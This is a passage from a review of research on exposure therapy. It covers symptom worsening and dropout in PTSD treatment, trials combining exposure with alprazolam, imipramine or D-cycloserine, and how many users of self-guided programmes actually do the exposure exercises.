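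Larsen and colleagues describe the effects as small, which is fair for the average scores. But 47% of women with an exacerbation still had PTSD, compared with 13% of those without one, which is a large difference even though only about 40 women had an exacerbation. This difference doesn't show that the exacerbation caused the poorer result. Losing her job or meeting her attacker during treatment could make a woman worse for a while and also limit her recovery.

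Women who had an exacerbation still improved, from an average of 30 points before treatment to 15 after it. A therapist therefore has little reason to stop treatment because a patient's symptoms worsen for one week. In both studies, women whose symptoms rose did no better than the others, so neither study supports the belief that patients must get worse before they get better.

### Worsening without treatment

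Some people with PTSD get worse with or without treatment, so researchers need to know how often people worsen while waiting for treatment. Jayawickreme, Cahill and colleagues (2014), in *Primum Non Nocere (First Do No Harm)*, pooled four trials with female assault survivors and compared 262 women who had completed prolonged exposure, or another treatment that included some exposure, with 99 who had been on a waiting list. Larsen and colleagues cite a similar comparison by Ehlers and colleagues (2014), and Krüger and colleagues cite one by Cloitre and colleagues (2002).

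| Study | What counted as worsening | Treatment | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayawickreme and colleagues | Rise larger than measurement error, before to after | 0% | 8.1% |
| Ehlers and colleagues | Rise larger than measurement error, before to after | 1.6% | 20% |
| Cloitre and colleagues | Rise in symptoms, before to after | 5% | 25% |
| Krüger and colleagues | Sudden, lasting rise during the first 12 weeks | 3% | 8% |

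In all four studies, fewer people got worse in treatment than on the waiting list. The first three compared symptoms only before and after treatment, so they can't show whether patients temporarily got worse during it.

Krüger and colleagues measured symptoms every week in 74 women with PTSD after childhood sexual abuse. Half received a 12-week residential treatment that taught them to manage strong emotions before they began exposure. The others waited for it and could have other treatment in the meantime. The researchers looked for sudden losses, meaning symptom increases of at least 7 points and at least a quarter of the previous score that lasted across several assessments. One treated woman had a sudden loss during the programme, compared with three on the waiting list, a difference that could be due to chance. This definition excludes the brief rises that Larsen and colleagues counted,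 so the 3% rate among treated women doesn't conflict with the 20% they found for prolonged exposure.

Concentrating the sessions into a few days could plausibly cause more harm. *Intensive prolonged exposure therapy for chronic PTSD patients following multiple trauma* (Hendriks, de Kleine and colleagues, 2018) reports on 73 patients who received twelve 90-minute sessions over four days, followed by four weekly booster sessions. All had survived repeated physical or sexual abuse and had been treated before without success. Nearly half had a medium or high risk of suicide.

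Nobody dropped out during the four-day intensive phase, and only 5% left during the booster phase. Two patients' symptoms worsened between the start of treatment and the first booster session. One patient went into hospital to prevent suicide. Average ratings of suicidal thoughts and self-harm did not change during the intensive phase. After treatment, 71% of patients had improved by at least 10 points on a clinical interview, but only 30% no longer had PTSD.

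The study had no control group, and its patients had agreed to an unusually demanding programme. The researchers also compared symptoms only before and after the four days, so they could not detect symptoms that worsened on the second day but improved again by the following week.

### How many patients leave

Estimates of dropout vary widely. Hendriks and colleagues cite an average of 18% across trials of PTSD treatments, with rates as high as 52%. Hernandez-Tejada, Muzzy and colleagues (2020), in *Peer support during in vivo exposure homework to reverse attrition*, put dropout from treatments such as prolonged exposure at 25% to 40% even in research settings. They say it regularly exceeds 30% for the treatments US veterans' and military services use.

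The highest dropout rate comes from the large Veterans Affairs trial that compared prolonged exposure with cognitive processing therapy. Harwood-Gross and colleagues report that 55% of veterans dropped out of prolonged exposure, compared with almost half in cognitive processing therapy. With dropout this high, a treatment can be very effective for people who finish it but still not help many of those who start.

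Dropout rates vary partly because studies define dropout differently. Larsen and colleagues counted anyone who did not complete the full treatment, whereas Hernandez-Tejada and colleagues planned not to count patients as dropouts if they had attended ten sessions or their symptoms had stayed below a clinical cut-off for two weeks. A patient who recovers by the seventh session and stops coming would be a dropout only under the first definition.

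Researchers disagree about whether exposure itself causes patients to drop out. Hembree, Foa and colleagues found no difference in dropout between exposure and other forms of CBT across 25 controlled studies (*Do patients drop out prematurely from exposure therapy for PTSD?*). The other treatments included eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), in which patients picture the trauma while their eyes follow the therapist's moving fingers. Comparing exposure with EMDR can't show how much facing the memory adds to dropout, because both treatments involve it.

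The review *Psychosocial interventions for survivors of rape and sexual assault experienced during adulthood* compared trauma-focused and non-trauma-focused treatments. Patients in trauma-focused treatments were more likely to drop out, while symptoms at the end of treatment differed little or not at all. A non-trauma-focused treatment might be a reasonable choice for survivors who would otherwise drop out.

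A shorter course may keep more people in treatment. Curto, Bulgin and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Prolonged Exposure Therapy in a Community Substance Use Treatment Program*, cite a dropout rate of 14% when patients had ten sessions in two weeks, compared with 33% for the standard schedule. This may be because patients on a weekly schedule have several days before each session to decide not to go back.

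### Why patients leave, and how they are when they do

Some patients leave because treatment is too distressing. Brand, Bendall and colleagues (2020), in *Trauma-focused imaginal exposure for auditory hallucinations*, offered six sessions of imaginal exposure to people who heard voices they connected with past trauma. Fourteen people started and three left early, two of whom said their distress had increased and their symptoms had worsened. One of the two agreed to a follow-up assessment, and by then that person's symptoms had returned to their earlier level.

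Some patients may need more support with the homework. Hernandez-Tejada and colleagues describe a survey in which about half the patients who had dropped out of prolonged exposure said they would have been more likely to finish if someone who had completed the treatment had helped them with the real-life exercises. In a pilot study, more than half of those who had dropped out agreed to return when offered such a companion. Having company might act as a safety behaviour, but the companion would help for only three or four weeks, and patients who have stopped coming aren't doing any exposure.

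Some patients drop out because they feel better. Szafranski, Smith and colleagues (2017) ask in *High rates of PTSD treatment dropout* whether high dropout rates are a "red herring", since some people who leave early have already improved substantially. Kehle-Forbes et al. describe these patients as a minority and note that most people gain more by staying in treatment.

Improvement before leaving is also weak evidence that the treatment helped. Jayawickreme and colleagues examined the trial with the most dropouts, in which 49 of the 57 women who left had completed at least one later questionnaire. Of these 49, 59% had improved by more than measurement error and 6% had got worse. Women on the waiting list, who had received no treatment, did about as well, with 52% improving and 5% getting worse.

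### How dropout can make distress look harmless

Researchers can count symptom worsening only if the patient fills in a questionnaire after it happens, so they miss it when a patient gets worse after a session and never comes back.

Suppose 100 people begin imaginal exposure and 20 get much worse in the next few days. Ten of those 20 drop out before the next questionnaire. Later, one in ten of the remaining patients drops out, whether or not they got worse.

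| | Got worse | Did not get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Began imaginal exposure | 20 | 80 |
| Left before the next questionnaire | 10 | 0 |
| Remained in the data | 10 | 80 |
| Dropped out later | 1 | 8 |
| Dropout rate in the data | 10% | 10% |
| True dropout rate | 55% | 10% |

Twenty percent of patients got worse, and more than half of those patients dropped out. A researcher with these data would instead report that 11% got worse and that worsening was unrelated to dropout.

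Larsen and colleagues excluded 37 women who had left before the fourth session or had too little data. Of these, 23 had attended only one or two sessions, so they left before they had to recount the trauma. Even if the other 14 had all got worse after the third session, the share of women with an exacerbation at session 4 would rise only from 12% to 18%. The finding that most women do not get worse is therefore fairly secure.

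The finding that worsening was unrelated to dropout is much less certain, because those 14 women are the ones who could have shown a link. There was also a hint of a link among the women who stayed long enough for the researchers to include them. Another 14 women in this group had a rise of more than 12 points, twice the usual threshold, and four of them (29%) did not complete treatment, compared with 15% of the whole sample. These numbers are too small to establish a difference.

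Dropout is less likely to explain why worsening was less common in treatment than on waiting lists. Jayawickreme and colleagues analysed only women who completed treatment, and 105 others had dropped out of the treatment groups. For worsening to be as common in treatment as on the waiting list, about 30 of those 105 (29%) would have to have got worse. In the trial where the researchers could check, 6% of the women who dropped out had got worse. The true rate may be higher, since a woman's last questionnaire could have come before the session that made her leave, but it would have to be nearly five times as high to eliminate the difference.

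### The dispute over complex PTSD and psychosis

Some of the concern about symptom worsening goes back to a 1999 trial by Tarrier and colleagues, in which 31% of patients given imaginal exposure got worse, compared with 9% of those given cognitive therapy. Devilly and Foa objected that the researchers had counted any rise of one point or more as worsening, even though a one-point rise is well within measurement error. Other measures in the trial showed no such difference between the treatments, and the difference had disappeared six months later.

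Those who think therapists are too cautious can also point out that Larsen and colleagues could not predict exacerbations from childhood abuse, depression or panic disorder. Therapists often give these as reasons to avoid exposure. Hendriks and colleagues add that their patients had symptoms of complex PTSD, which also involves trouble managing emotions, a very negative view of oneself and difficulties in relationships. Some clinicians want these patients to spend months learning to manage their emotions before they face any traumatic memories. If that preparation isn't needed, it delays effective treatment for people who have often been ill for years.

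There is similar evidence for psychosis, which includes hallucinations and delusions. *The effectiveness and tolerability of trauma-focused psychotherapies for psychotic symptoms* (Reid, Cole et al., 2024) describes a trial with 155 people who had both PTSD and a psychotic disorder. Fewer people had exacerbations or other adverse events with prolonged exposure or EMDR than with usual care. A quarter of those in prolonged exposure dropped out, no more than in many studies of people without psychosis.

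Critics reply that these studies leave out the patients therapists worry about most. The trials that Jayawickreme and colleagues pooled excluded women who were severely suicidal or dependent on alcohol or drugs. Dropout rates also omit people who never start treatment, and 24 of the 56 people whom Brand and colleagues screened did not want a trauma-focused therapy. Of the 12 people who completed the study's satisfaction survey, three reported severe distress that they had felt unable to manage, although all 12 would recommend the treatment to a friend. Reid and colleagues concluded that these treatments cause few adverse events in people with psychotic symptoms, but several of the 17 studies they reviewed did not report adverse events at all.

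*Evidence-based treatment for adult women with child abuse-related Complex PTSD* (Dorrepaal, Thomaes and colleagues, 2014) provides the most direct support for caution. In the studies of complex PTSD, treatments that taught women to manage emotions had lower dropout rates and higher recovery rates than treatments with exposure. However, there were only four such trials, and the comparisons were mostly between different trials, whose patients may have differed in other ways.

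The two sides are partly talking about different risks. There is good evidence that people who complete prolonged exposure rarely end up with worse PTSD, but much less evidence about how many people find the treatment unbearable. A therapist can take the second risk seriously and still offer the treatment, for example by making it less intense. In *Graduated exposure to traumatic events decreases distress during prolonged exposure therapy*, patients who worked on several traumatic events in a graduated way reported an average peak distress of 75 out of 100 for their worst trauma, compared with 88 in standard treatment. Lower distress might persuade more people to stay in treatment, but the difference in ratings doesn't establish that it does.

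It is also unclear whether patients with complex PTSD need preparation first. Few patients got worse in either Krüger and colleagues' study, where they had about four weeks of preparation, or Hendriks and colleagues' study, where they had almost none. But neither study compared the same treatment with and without preparation. A later trial by Cloitre and colleagues compared three phased treatments. Between 3.6% and 15% of patients got worse, depending on the treatment, but the differences could be due to chance.

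## Drug trials in which relief during exposure did or did not cost lasting gains

A therapist could make exposure more bearable by giving the patient a tranquilliser first. Ruth, for example, could take her tablet before going into the supermarket instead of carrying it in her pocket. Trials of shorter sessions could not isolate the effect of relief, because shortening an exposure reduces the amount of practice as well as the time patients have to calm down. A pill can lower fear while the exercise stays the same, so researchers can compare it with a placebo to see whether relief helped or harmed what patients learned.

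Drugs that relieve fear can also cause drowsiness or impair memory, and most patients eventually stop taking them. A poor result after drug-assisted exposure therefore doesn't prove that the relief caused it.

### Alprazolam before a flight

Alprazolam (Xanax) is a benzodiazepine, a class of fast-acting tranquillisers that also includes diazepam (Valium). Wilhelm and Roth (1997), in *Acute and delayed effects of alprazolam on flight phobics during exposure*, studied 28 women with a phobia of flying. Each took two flights of about 12 minutes, a week apart, in a 20-seat plane without a companion. Ninety minutes before the first flight, half took 1 mg of alprazolam and half took a placebo. Nobody took a pill before the second flight.

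The table shows average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, shortly after take-off. Some come from a longer German report of the same experiment, *Akute und verzögerte Effekte von Alprazolam auf Flugphobiker während Exposition in vivo* (Wilhelm and Roth, 1998).

| Rating | Alprazolam group, flight 1 | Alprazolam group, flight 2 | Placebo group, flight 1 | Placebo group, flight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
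| Anxiety | 5.0 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Tension | 3.9 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Wish to leave | 3.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 4.6 |

The women who took alprazolam had a much easier first flight but a much harder second one. One of the 14 had a panic attack on the first flight, and ten did on the second. In the placebo group, anxiety fell between flights, as expected with exposure. On the second flight, the alprazolam group was more anxious than the placebo group. This difference was highly significant, but the difference in panic attacks narrowly missed significance.

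Alprazolam reduced the women's reported distress on the first flight, but their hearts beat faster than those of women on placebo (114 beats a minute against 105), and they also breathed faster. A therapist would have thought the flight went well based on distress ratings, but perhaps not based on heart rate.

This experiment is the clearest demonstration that a calmer exposure can be followed by a worse one. But it was small, with one dose, two very short flights and no later follow-up, so it can't show that easier flights are harmful in general. *Aviophobia and its relationship to stress and epileptic-like symptoms*, a review of research on fear of flying, reports that lower anxiety during an exposure flight was the best predictor of long-term success. Low fear may therefore be a good sign, but a misleading one if a drug produced it.

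### Alprazolam over weeks of treatment

Marks, Swinson and colleagues (1993), in *Alprazolam and Exposure Alone and Combined in Panic Disorder with Agoraphobia*, tested a longer course of treatment in London and Toronto. They randomly assigned 154 patients to alprazolam or placebo, combined with either exposure or relaxation, which served as a psychological placebo. Treatment lasted eight weeks, and the alprazolam dose was high, at 5 mg a day. Patients then came off the pills over another eight weeks, and the researchers followed them until week 43.

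Panic attacks declined in all four groups, even in patients who had only placebo and relaxation. By the end of treatment, exposure had about twice the effect of alprazolam on phobias and disability. Patients lost their gains from alprazolam after they stopped taking it but kept their gains from exposure. Adding alprazolam to exposure helped slightly during the eight weeks of treatment but impaired improvement afterwards.

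The evidence in PTSD is weaker. In *A Randomized, Double-Blind Evaluation of d-Cycloserine or Alprazolam*, Rothbaum, Price and colleagues (2014) treated 156 veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan with five sessions of virtual reality exposure. Half an hour before each session, each veteran took either D-cycloserine (a drug meant to strengthen learning), 0.25 mg of alprazolam or a placebo.

Clinician-rated PTSD severity improved by almost the same amount in the alprazolam and placebo groups (18.4 and 18.8 points). The alprazolam group had higher scores after treatment, but it had also started with higher scores. Three months later, 83% of the alprazolam group still had PTSD, compared with 48% of the placebo group. Rothbaum and colleagues reported no such difference at their other assessments. However, the gap at six months was nearly as large (76% against 43%), and a simple test of the published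 counts gives *p* = .02.

Many veterans had left by the three-month follow-up, which covers only 29 of the 50 assigned to alprazolam and 23 of the 53 assigned to placebo, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. *The Impact of Benzodiazepine Management*, a letter about the trial, objects that the dose was too low to work and suggests that 2 to 3 mg would have been more effective. If the pill gave veterans little relief, the trial provides little evidence about how relief affects learning.

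### Imipramine and cognitive behavioural therapy

Antidepressants work more slowly than benzodiazepines, and patients take them every day rather than before an exercise. *Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy, Imipramine, or Their Combination for Panic Disorder* (Barlow, Gorman and colleagues, 2000) compared five treatments in 312 patients. Imipramine, an older antidepressant, was then a standard drug for panic disorder. The CBT included exposure to bodily sensations, work on anxious thoughts and breathing retraining.

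Patients had weekly treatment for three months. Those who responded had monthly sessions for another six months, and then most stopped all treatment. The first three rows of the table show the percentage of all patients in each arm whose panic symptoms had fallen by at least 40%. The last row covers only patients who were doing well when treatment stopped.

| Time | CBT alone | CBT + placebo | CBT + imipramine | Imipramine alone | Placebo alone |
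|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | 49% | 57% | 60% | 46% | 22% |
| After 9 months | 40% | 47% | 57% | 38% | 13% |
| 6 months after stopping | 32% | 41% | 25% | 20% | 9% |
| 6 months after stopping, earlier responders only | 85% | 83% | 50% | 60% | 100% (3 patients) |

CBT with imipramine had the highest response rate while treatment continued. Six months after treatment stopped, half of the patients who had responded to that combination were still well, compared with more than 80% of those who had responded to CBT alone or with a placebo.

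The finding is less secure than it appears in the last row, because the groups compared there are no longer randomised. Imipramine may have helped some patients respond who would not have responded to CBT alone, and those patients may have needed longer treatment anyway. Counting everyone originally assigned avoids this problem, but the difference between 25% and 41% was then not statistically significant (*p* = .08). The trial is also weak evidence about relief during an exercise, since imipramine acted all day for months.

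### Why the gains might fade

Taking a pill can act as a safety behaviour. According to the inhibitory learning model, a tranquilliser would reduce expectancy violation, so Ruth would learn less from not fainting in the queue.

The flight experiment fits this account only partly. Most women guessed correctly whether they had taken alprazolam, so those who had could have credited it with their easy flight and expected trouble without it. But before the second flight, both groups expected about the same anxiety (6.7 and 6.5), and less than they had expected before the first, so the alprazolam group did not foresee that they would need the drug. Ratings of fear of dying and fear of losing control during the flights changed for the worse in the alprazolam group compared with the placebo group. However, these ratings measured how strong the fears were, not how likely the women thought the harm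 was, so they don't show whether expectations of harm changed differently between the groups.

Another explanation, from Foa and Kozak's theory, is that alprazolam left too little fear active for the memory to change. The women's self-reports support this, but their racing hearts do not.

#### Learning tied to the drug state

People and animals may recall something less well if they learned it under a drug and try to remember it without one. Psychologists call this state-dependent learning. State-dependent extinction would be a form of renewal in which the change of context happens inside the body. Rothbaum and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Bouton's group that reported this effect with two benzodiazepines.

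Wilhelm and Roth considered weakened exposure and learning that depends on the drug state the two most plausible explanations for their results. Their design can't separate the two, because both groups flew without a drug the second time. Telling them apart would require also giving some women alprazolam before the second flight. If learning depends on the drug state, women who took alprazolam before both flights should do at least as well on the second as women taking it for the first time. If alprazolam weakens learning, the women who took it both times should do worse.

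State dependence alone would return fear to its starting level. The alprazolam group's fear on the second flight was higher than that, at least when compared with the placebo group's on the first flight (8.5 against 7.4). Wilhelm and Roth suggest that the unexpected return of symptoms the drug had suppressed alarmed the women, who might then have taken a pounding heart as a sign of disaster and become even more frightened. The researchers thought that warning the women about a possible setback would probably have reduced this effect.

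#### Credit given to the pill

Patients who think a drug made them better may doubt that they can manage without it. *The Effect of Attributional Processes Concerning Medication* suggests that this weakens their sense of mastery and could explain why relapse is more common after medication.

Basoglu, Marks and colleagues (1994), in *Alprazolam and exposure for panic disorder with agoraphobia*, studied 40 patients from the London and Toronto trial who were much better after eight weeks. The patients rated how much they credited the pills or their own efforts for their improvement. Those who credited the pills and felt less confident about coping without them had worse withdrawal symptoms and lost more of their gains. Initial severity did not independently predict relapse, so it does not easily explain the link.

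Patients who credited alprazolam with their improvement may have been right. If the drug had produced most of the improvement, they would have lost those gains after stopping it, whatever they believed. The placebo group is more informative because its pills contained no drug that could wear off. Crediting the pills also predicted relapse in that group, though less strongly. This supports a role for belief, but the analysis was correlational and the sample was small.

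Barlow and colleagues' trial suggests that taking a pill does not by itself undermine therapy. Patients who had CBT with a placebo did at least as well six months after stopping treatment as those who had CBT alone. But some may have suspected they were on placebo and credited themselves with their improvement.

#### Withdrawal

Stopping a benzodiazepine after weeks of daily use can cause anxiety, which a patient might mistake for relapse. Withdrawal could account for some of the loss in the London and Toronto trial, although patients reduced their dose over eight weeks and the follow-up continued for 27 weeks after that.

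Withdrawal can't plausibly explain the flight results, since the women had taken a single dose a week earlier. In the imipramine trial, patients stopped the drug over one or two weeks, so if withdrawal had caused the relapses, most should have occurred soon afterwards. Of nine patients who relapsed after the combined treatment, one relapsed in the first month and the others were spread over the next five. Barlow and colleagues concluded that withdrawal played little role.

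### When medication did not spoil exposure

Benzodiazepines do not always make exposure less effective. Wilhelm and Roth cite a 1972 study in which a single dose of diazepam improved the results of exposure for specific phobias. Patients faced what they feared as the drug was wearing off, so it may have made the start easier but helped them less by the end. A later study in agoraphobia found no advantage. The *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety* conclude that adding benzodiazepines to exposure for specific phobias brings no extra benefit, but not that it does harm.

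Therapy can also help people come off a tranquilliser. In *Predictors of alprazolam discontinuation with and without cognitive behavior therapy*, 13 patients with panic disorder stopped alprazolam on schedule and were still drug-free three months later. Nine had received CBT alongside the drug. The best predictor was how much patients' fear of anxiety symptoms had fallen by the time they came off the drug, which correctly classified 85% of them. This may mean that alprazolam does less lasting harm if patients get to learn, as the dose falls, that they can cope with a racing heart.

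These findings do not support conclusions about every antidepressant. Doctors now usually prescribe selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) before older drugs such as imipramine. Barlow and colleagues expected that an SSRI would have given similar results in their trial, but their prediction was about panic disorder. Their data give no reason to think that taking an SSRI would make people with OCD or PTSD lose the benefits of exposure, or that they should stop taking it before treatment.

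### D-cycloserine and fear at the end of a session

D-cycloserine is an old tuberculosis antibiotic that also acts on the NMDA receptor, a protein in brain cells that is involved in learning. Researchers give it to help the brain store what a person has learned during exposure. *Neuroenhancement of Exposure Therapy in Anxiety Disorders* explains that the drug does not calm patients. Unlike a tranquilliser, it is not meant to change how an exercise feels.

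In the first trial (2004), 27 people with a fear of heights had two sessions of virtual reality exposure, according to a table in *D-Cycloserine as an augmentation strategy for cognitive behavioral therapy of anxiety disorders*. Those who took D-cycloserine before the sessions improved more than those who took a placebo, and they still had the advantage three months later. A later trial with 29 people who feared heights found no overall benefit from taking the drug after each session.

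Smits, Rosenfield and colleagues (2013), in *D-Cycloserine Enhancement of Fear Extinction Is Specific to Successful Exposure Sessions*, reanalysed that later trial using the fear ratings patients gave just before an exercise ended. D-cycloserine helped patients who finished with low fear, but those who finished with high fear tended to do worse on it than on placebo. One interpretation is that the drug strengthens whatever memory the session leaves, so it may strengthen the fear memory of a patient who is still very afraid at the end.

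This is some of the best evidence that fear at the end of a session can matter. The measure was the level of fear rather than its fall, so the finding doesn't support the halving rule. A patient who goes from 90 to 45 meets the rule but may finish more afraid than one who goes from 40 to 30. The finding also concerns how well a drug works, and end fear might not matter in this way in ordinary exposure. The sample was small, the analysis came after the trial, and patients weren't randomly assigned to finish calm or frightened.

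Other studies found similar patterns in social anxiety and with two other drugs meant to improve learning, but trials in PTSD and panic disorder did not replicate them. Rothbaum and colleagues found that D-cycloserine worked better in veterans whose peak distress fell more between sessions, and worse than placebo in those whose peak distress fell little. In the placebo group, the fall in peak distress did not predict recovery.

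#### A trial that used end fear to decide who got the drug

If low fear at the end of an exposure session marks it as worth remembering, doctors should be able to give D-cycloserine only after such sessions. Smits, Pollack and colleagues (2020) tested this in 152 adults in *Dose Timing of D-Cycloserine to Augment Exposure Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder*. All had four sessions of public-speaking exposure and took pills before and after each one, so that they would not know which contained the drug. The tailored group received D-cycloserine only after sessions that ended with fear at 40 or less out of 100.

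| Group | Average doses of D-cycloserine | Social anxiety at the start (0–144) | Social anxiety 3 months after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every session | 3.9 | 81 | 48 |
| After every session | 3.8 | 86 | 49 |
| Only after low-fear sessions | 2.2 | 86 | 60 |
| Placebo | 0 | 85 | 65 |

Patients who took the drug at every session improved more than those on placebo, but the tailored group did not. The number of sessions that ended with low fear made no difference to how much the drug helped. These results count against the rule that a rating of 40 identifies a session worth strengthening.

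These results do not settle whether fear at the end of a session affects outcome. The tailored group took fewer doses, and its disadvantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this. A different cut-off might have worked better, or the sessions that ended with fear above 40 might not have been frightening enough to do harm. Smits and colleagues also varied who got the drug but did not vary how frightened patients were when they finished. Their results differed by site, with no clear benefit from D-cycloserine in Boston.

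#### The pooled results

D-cycloserine's average benefit is small. Smits and colleagues describe a 2017 analysis of individual patients' data from 21 studies, in which it improved symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations more than placebo by the end of treatment. At that effect size, the average patient on the drug does better than about 60% of patients on placebo. At follow-up the difference was 0.19 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant. A later analysis found larger effects when patients took more doses and took them more than an hour before the session. *d-Cycloserine in Exposure-Based Treatment*, another pooled analysis, found a minimal benefit in anxiety disorders and no significant benefit in OCD or PTSD.

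D-cycloserine may even have done harm in PTSD. Rodrigues, Figueira and colleagues (2014) report in *Does D-Cycloserine Enhance Exposure Therapy for Anxiety Disorders in Humans?* that *A randomized placebo controlled trial of D cycloserine and exposure therapy* (2012) found less improvement in veterans given the drug than in those given placebo, but that it had only 26 participants. *Enhancing exposure therapy for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, a much larger trial with 192 military personnel, found no significant difference. *New Agents in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* describes two small trials in panic disorder that also found no benefit.

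## Whether people do the exposure exercises in self-guided programmes and therapy chatbots

Most of the treatments described so far relied on a therapist to choose the exercises, persuade the patient to start and encourage them to stay. Self-guided programmes leave much of this to the user. An app could explain to Ruth why she should join the supermarket queue and remind her on Saturday morning, but she could close it and have her groceries delivered. She would feel little distress that day because she had skipped the exposure.

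To find out whether a programme delivers exposure, researchers have to count the exercises people do. However, Lutz (2020) notes that many studies of adherence, meaning how closely people follow a treatment, used only general measures such as website visits or completed sessions.

### Leaving a programme and skipping its exercises

Someone who stops using a programme misses the exposures along with everything else. This attrition has many causes, including lack of time, dull material and feeling better. Someone who reads every lesson but does none of the exposures is more likely to be avoiding them.

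The clearest evidence that people skip the exercises comes from *Does remote match reality?*, which compares a self-help app for panic disorder and agoraphobia with face-to-face CBT. More than 85% of the app's users completed all the lessons about anxiety. The app also required at least five exercises in which users provoked symptoms or faced feared situations. Only 31 of the 55 people who shared their app data (56%) completed that many, and a quarter recorded none.

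Attrition can't explain all of this. Only 11 app users dropped out, so at least 13 of those who did fewer than the minimum five exercises stayed in the study. Some of them may have practised without recording it, and others may have been too busy. In the therapist-led treatment that Hilleke and colleagues studied, patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia did 13.4 exercises on average, and only 9% did five or fewer. Every patient in that analysis had done at least one exercise, so the comparison somewhat favours therapist-led treatment.

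Researchers sometimes count people who don't do the exposure exercises as dropouts. In a pilot study of internet treatment for OCD, *Internet-based cognitive behavior therapy for obsessive compulsive disorder*, three of the 23 participants never began exposure, saying they had lacked time or found it hard to get started. The researchers counted them as dropouts, even though they gave these reasons at the final assessment.

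In other programmes, most people leave before they reach any exposure. *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students* describes an eight-session programme in which at least half the students completed two sessions or fewer. According to *Dropout and completion in iCBT for university students*, which appears to describe the same programme, exposure was an option in the fifth and sixth modules. An exposure exercise therefore can't have frightened most students into leaving, though some may have known that one was coming.

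Dropouts can also include people who did the exercises. In *Mobile App–Guided Exposure Therapy for Panic Disorder With and Without Agoraphobia*, researchers lost contact with 43% of the exposure app's users by follow-up. They suggest that some users had finished the main part of the programme and saw no further benefit in staying. About one in four users improved substantially compared with people on a waiting list or using a meditation app.

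### How many people start exposure

OCD-NET is a ten-week internet treatment for OCD in which a therapist supports the patient through written messages. *Implementing therapist‐guided internet‐delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Flygare, Lundström and colleagues, 2022) reports on 474 patients in three English health services. Of these, 261 (55%) reached the fourth module, which introduces exposure. The researchers counted patients as reaching the module if they had read its main text, so the share who did any exposure may have been lower.

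In a British trial, *Low-intensity cognitive-behaviour therapy interventions for obsessive-compulsive disorder compared to waiting list*, people using a computerised programme completed an average of 3.7 of its nine steps, but this average doesn't show how many of them faced something they feared.

Joyable, an online programme for social anxiety, counted exposures separately. It was open to anyone and had 3,384 registered users between 2014 and 2016. They completed an average of 12 activities but only 1.5 exposures.

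People did far more exposure in a trial of BT Steps, a self-help programme for OCD (Kobak, Greist and colleagues, 2015, *Computer-assisted cognitive behavior therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*). Of the 87 people given the programme for 12 weeks, 73 (84%) did at least one exposure, and the average was about 11. These were mostly well-educated volunteers without severe OCD or serious depression, and over a third were already in treatment. Three of the researchers, including Kobak and Greist, had a financial interest in the programme. Still, the trial shows that many people can do exposure without a therapist beside them.

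### Whether doing the exercises predicts improvement

In the BT Steps trial, OCD symptoms fell by 7.5 points on a 40-point scale in people who did at least one exposure and by 2.5 points in the 14 who did none. The difference was statistically significant, but those who did none may have been less motivated or had less time, and might have improved less anyway.

In *Behavior Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Guided by a Computer* (2002), 218 patients received a telephone version of the computer programme BT Steps, treatment from a clinician or relaxation training. Symptoms fell by 5.6 points with BT Steps, 8.0 with a clinician and 1.7 with relaxation. The clinicians' advantage disappeared when patients completed at least one exposure session on their own, which 36 did. This suggests that the programme's main weakness was getting people started. But those 36 patients were probably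 more motivated than the rest, and a sample that small could easily hide a remaining difference.

*The Effect of Shame on Patients With Social Anxiety Disorder* measured involvement by how many words people wrote in their homework. People who wrote more in the exposure module had larger reductions in shame, which were associated with larger reductions in social anxiety. Word counts are a rough measure of involvement, since someone can write a lot about a short conversation.

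People who finish more of a programme also tend to improve more. In *Effectiveness and prediction of treatment adherence to guided internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy*, patients with health anxiety improved by an estimated 10.0 points if they completed all 12 modules and by 8.1 points if they completed six. The analysis counted completed modules, so it can't separate the effect of facing a fear from the effect of reading about it.

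### Guided and unguided programmes

In *Effect of Internet-Based vs Face-to-Face Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Adults*, Lundström, Flygare and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 120 people with OCD to see a therapist face to face, use OCD-NET with messages from a therapist, or use OCD-NET alone. The table shows results three months after treatment.

| | Face-to-face | Guided online | Unguided online |
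|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist time | 120 minutes a week | 11 minutes a week | None for support |
| Responded to treatment | 77% | 45% | 16% |
| In remission | 45% | 15% | 10% |

Unguided treatment was clearly worse than seeing a therapist. The difference between guided and unguided treatment was not statistically significant, though it looks large. The main results don't include how many exposures people did, so they can't show whether guidance helped by getting people to do more. Therapists in the guided group unlocked each module only after the patient had done the previous homework, whereas unguided users could open everything from the start. Any benefit of guidance could come from this structure as well as from the messages.

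Kobak and colleagues counted exposures and found that people did about as many with a coach as without, averaging 11.2 without a coach, 10.1 with a lay coach and 10.8 with a therapist as coach. Symptoms also improved about equally in all three groups. But even the group without a coach got a welcome call from the project manager, which may have shown them that there was a person behind the programme.

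Kobak and colleagues note that coaching had helped in earlier research. In one trial of the telephone version, a clinician called 22 patients at scheduled times, while another 22 had to ask for calls. Patients with scheduled calls did much more exposure and ritual-prevention homework (95% against 57%), dropped out less and improved more. The calls took only 76 minutes per patient over 17 weeks. People who avoid an exercise may also avoid asking for help with it, which could explain why scheduled calls worked better.

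Studies that measured only completion had mixed results. In the student programme, 27% of those given personal feedback from a coach completed at least seven of the eight sessions, compared with 16% of those given automated feedback. *The Effects of Nonclinician Guidance on Effectiveness and Process Outcomes* pooled three comparisons of unguided programmes with programmes guided by non-clinicians. Completion was higher with guidance in all three, but the combined result was too imprecise to rule out no effect. In the study of shame and social anxiety, dropout was higher in the guided group than in the self-help group. Human support probably helps some people to do exposure, but its effect seems to depend on what the helper does.

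### Self-guided virtual reality

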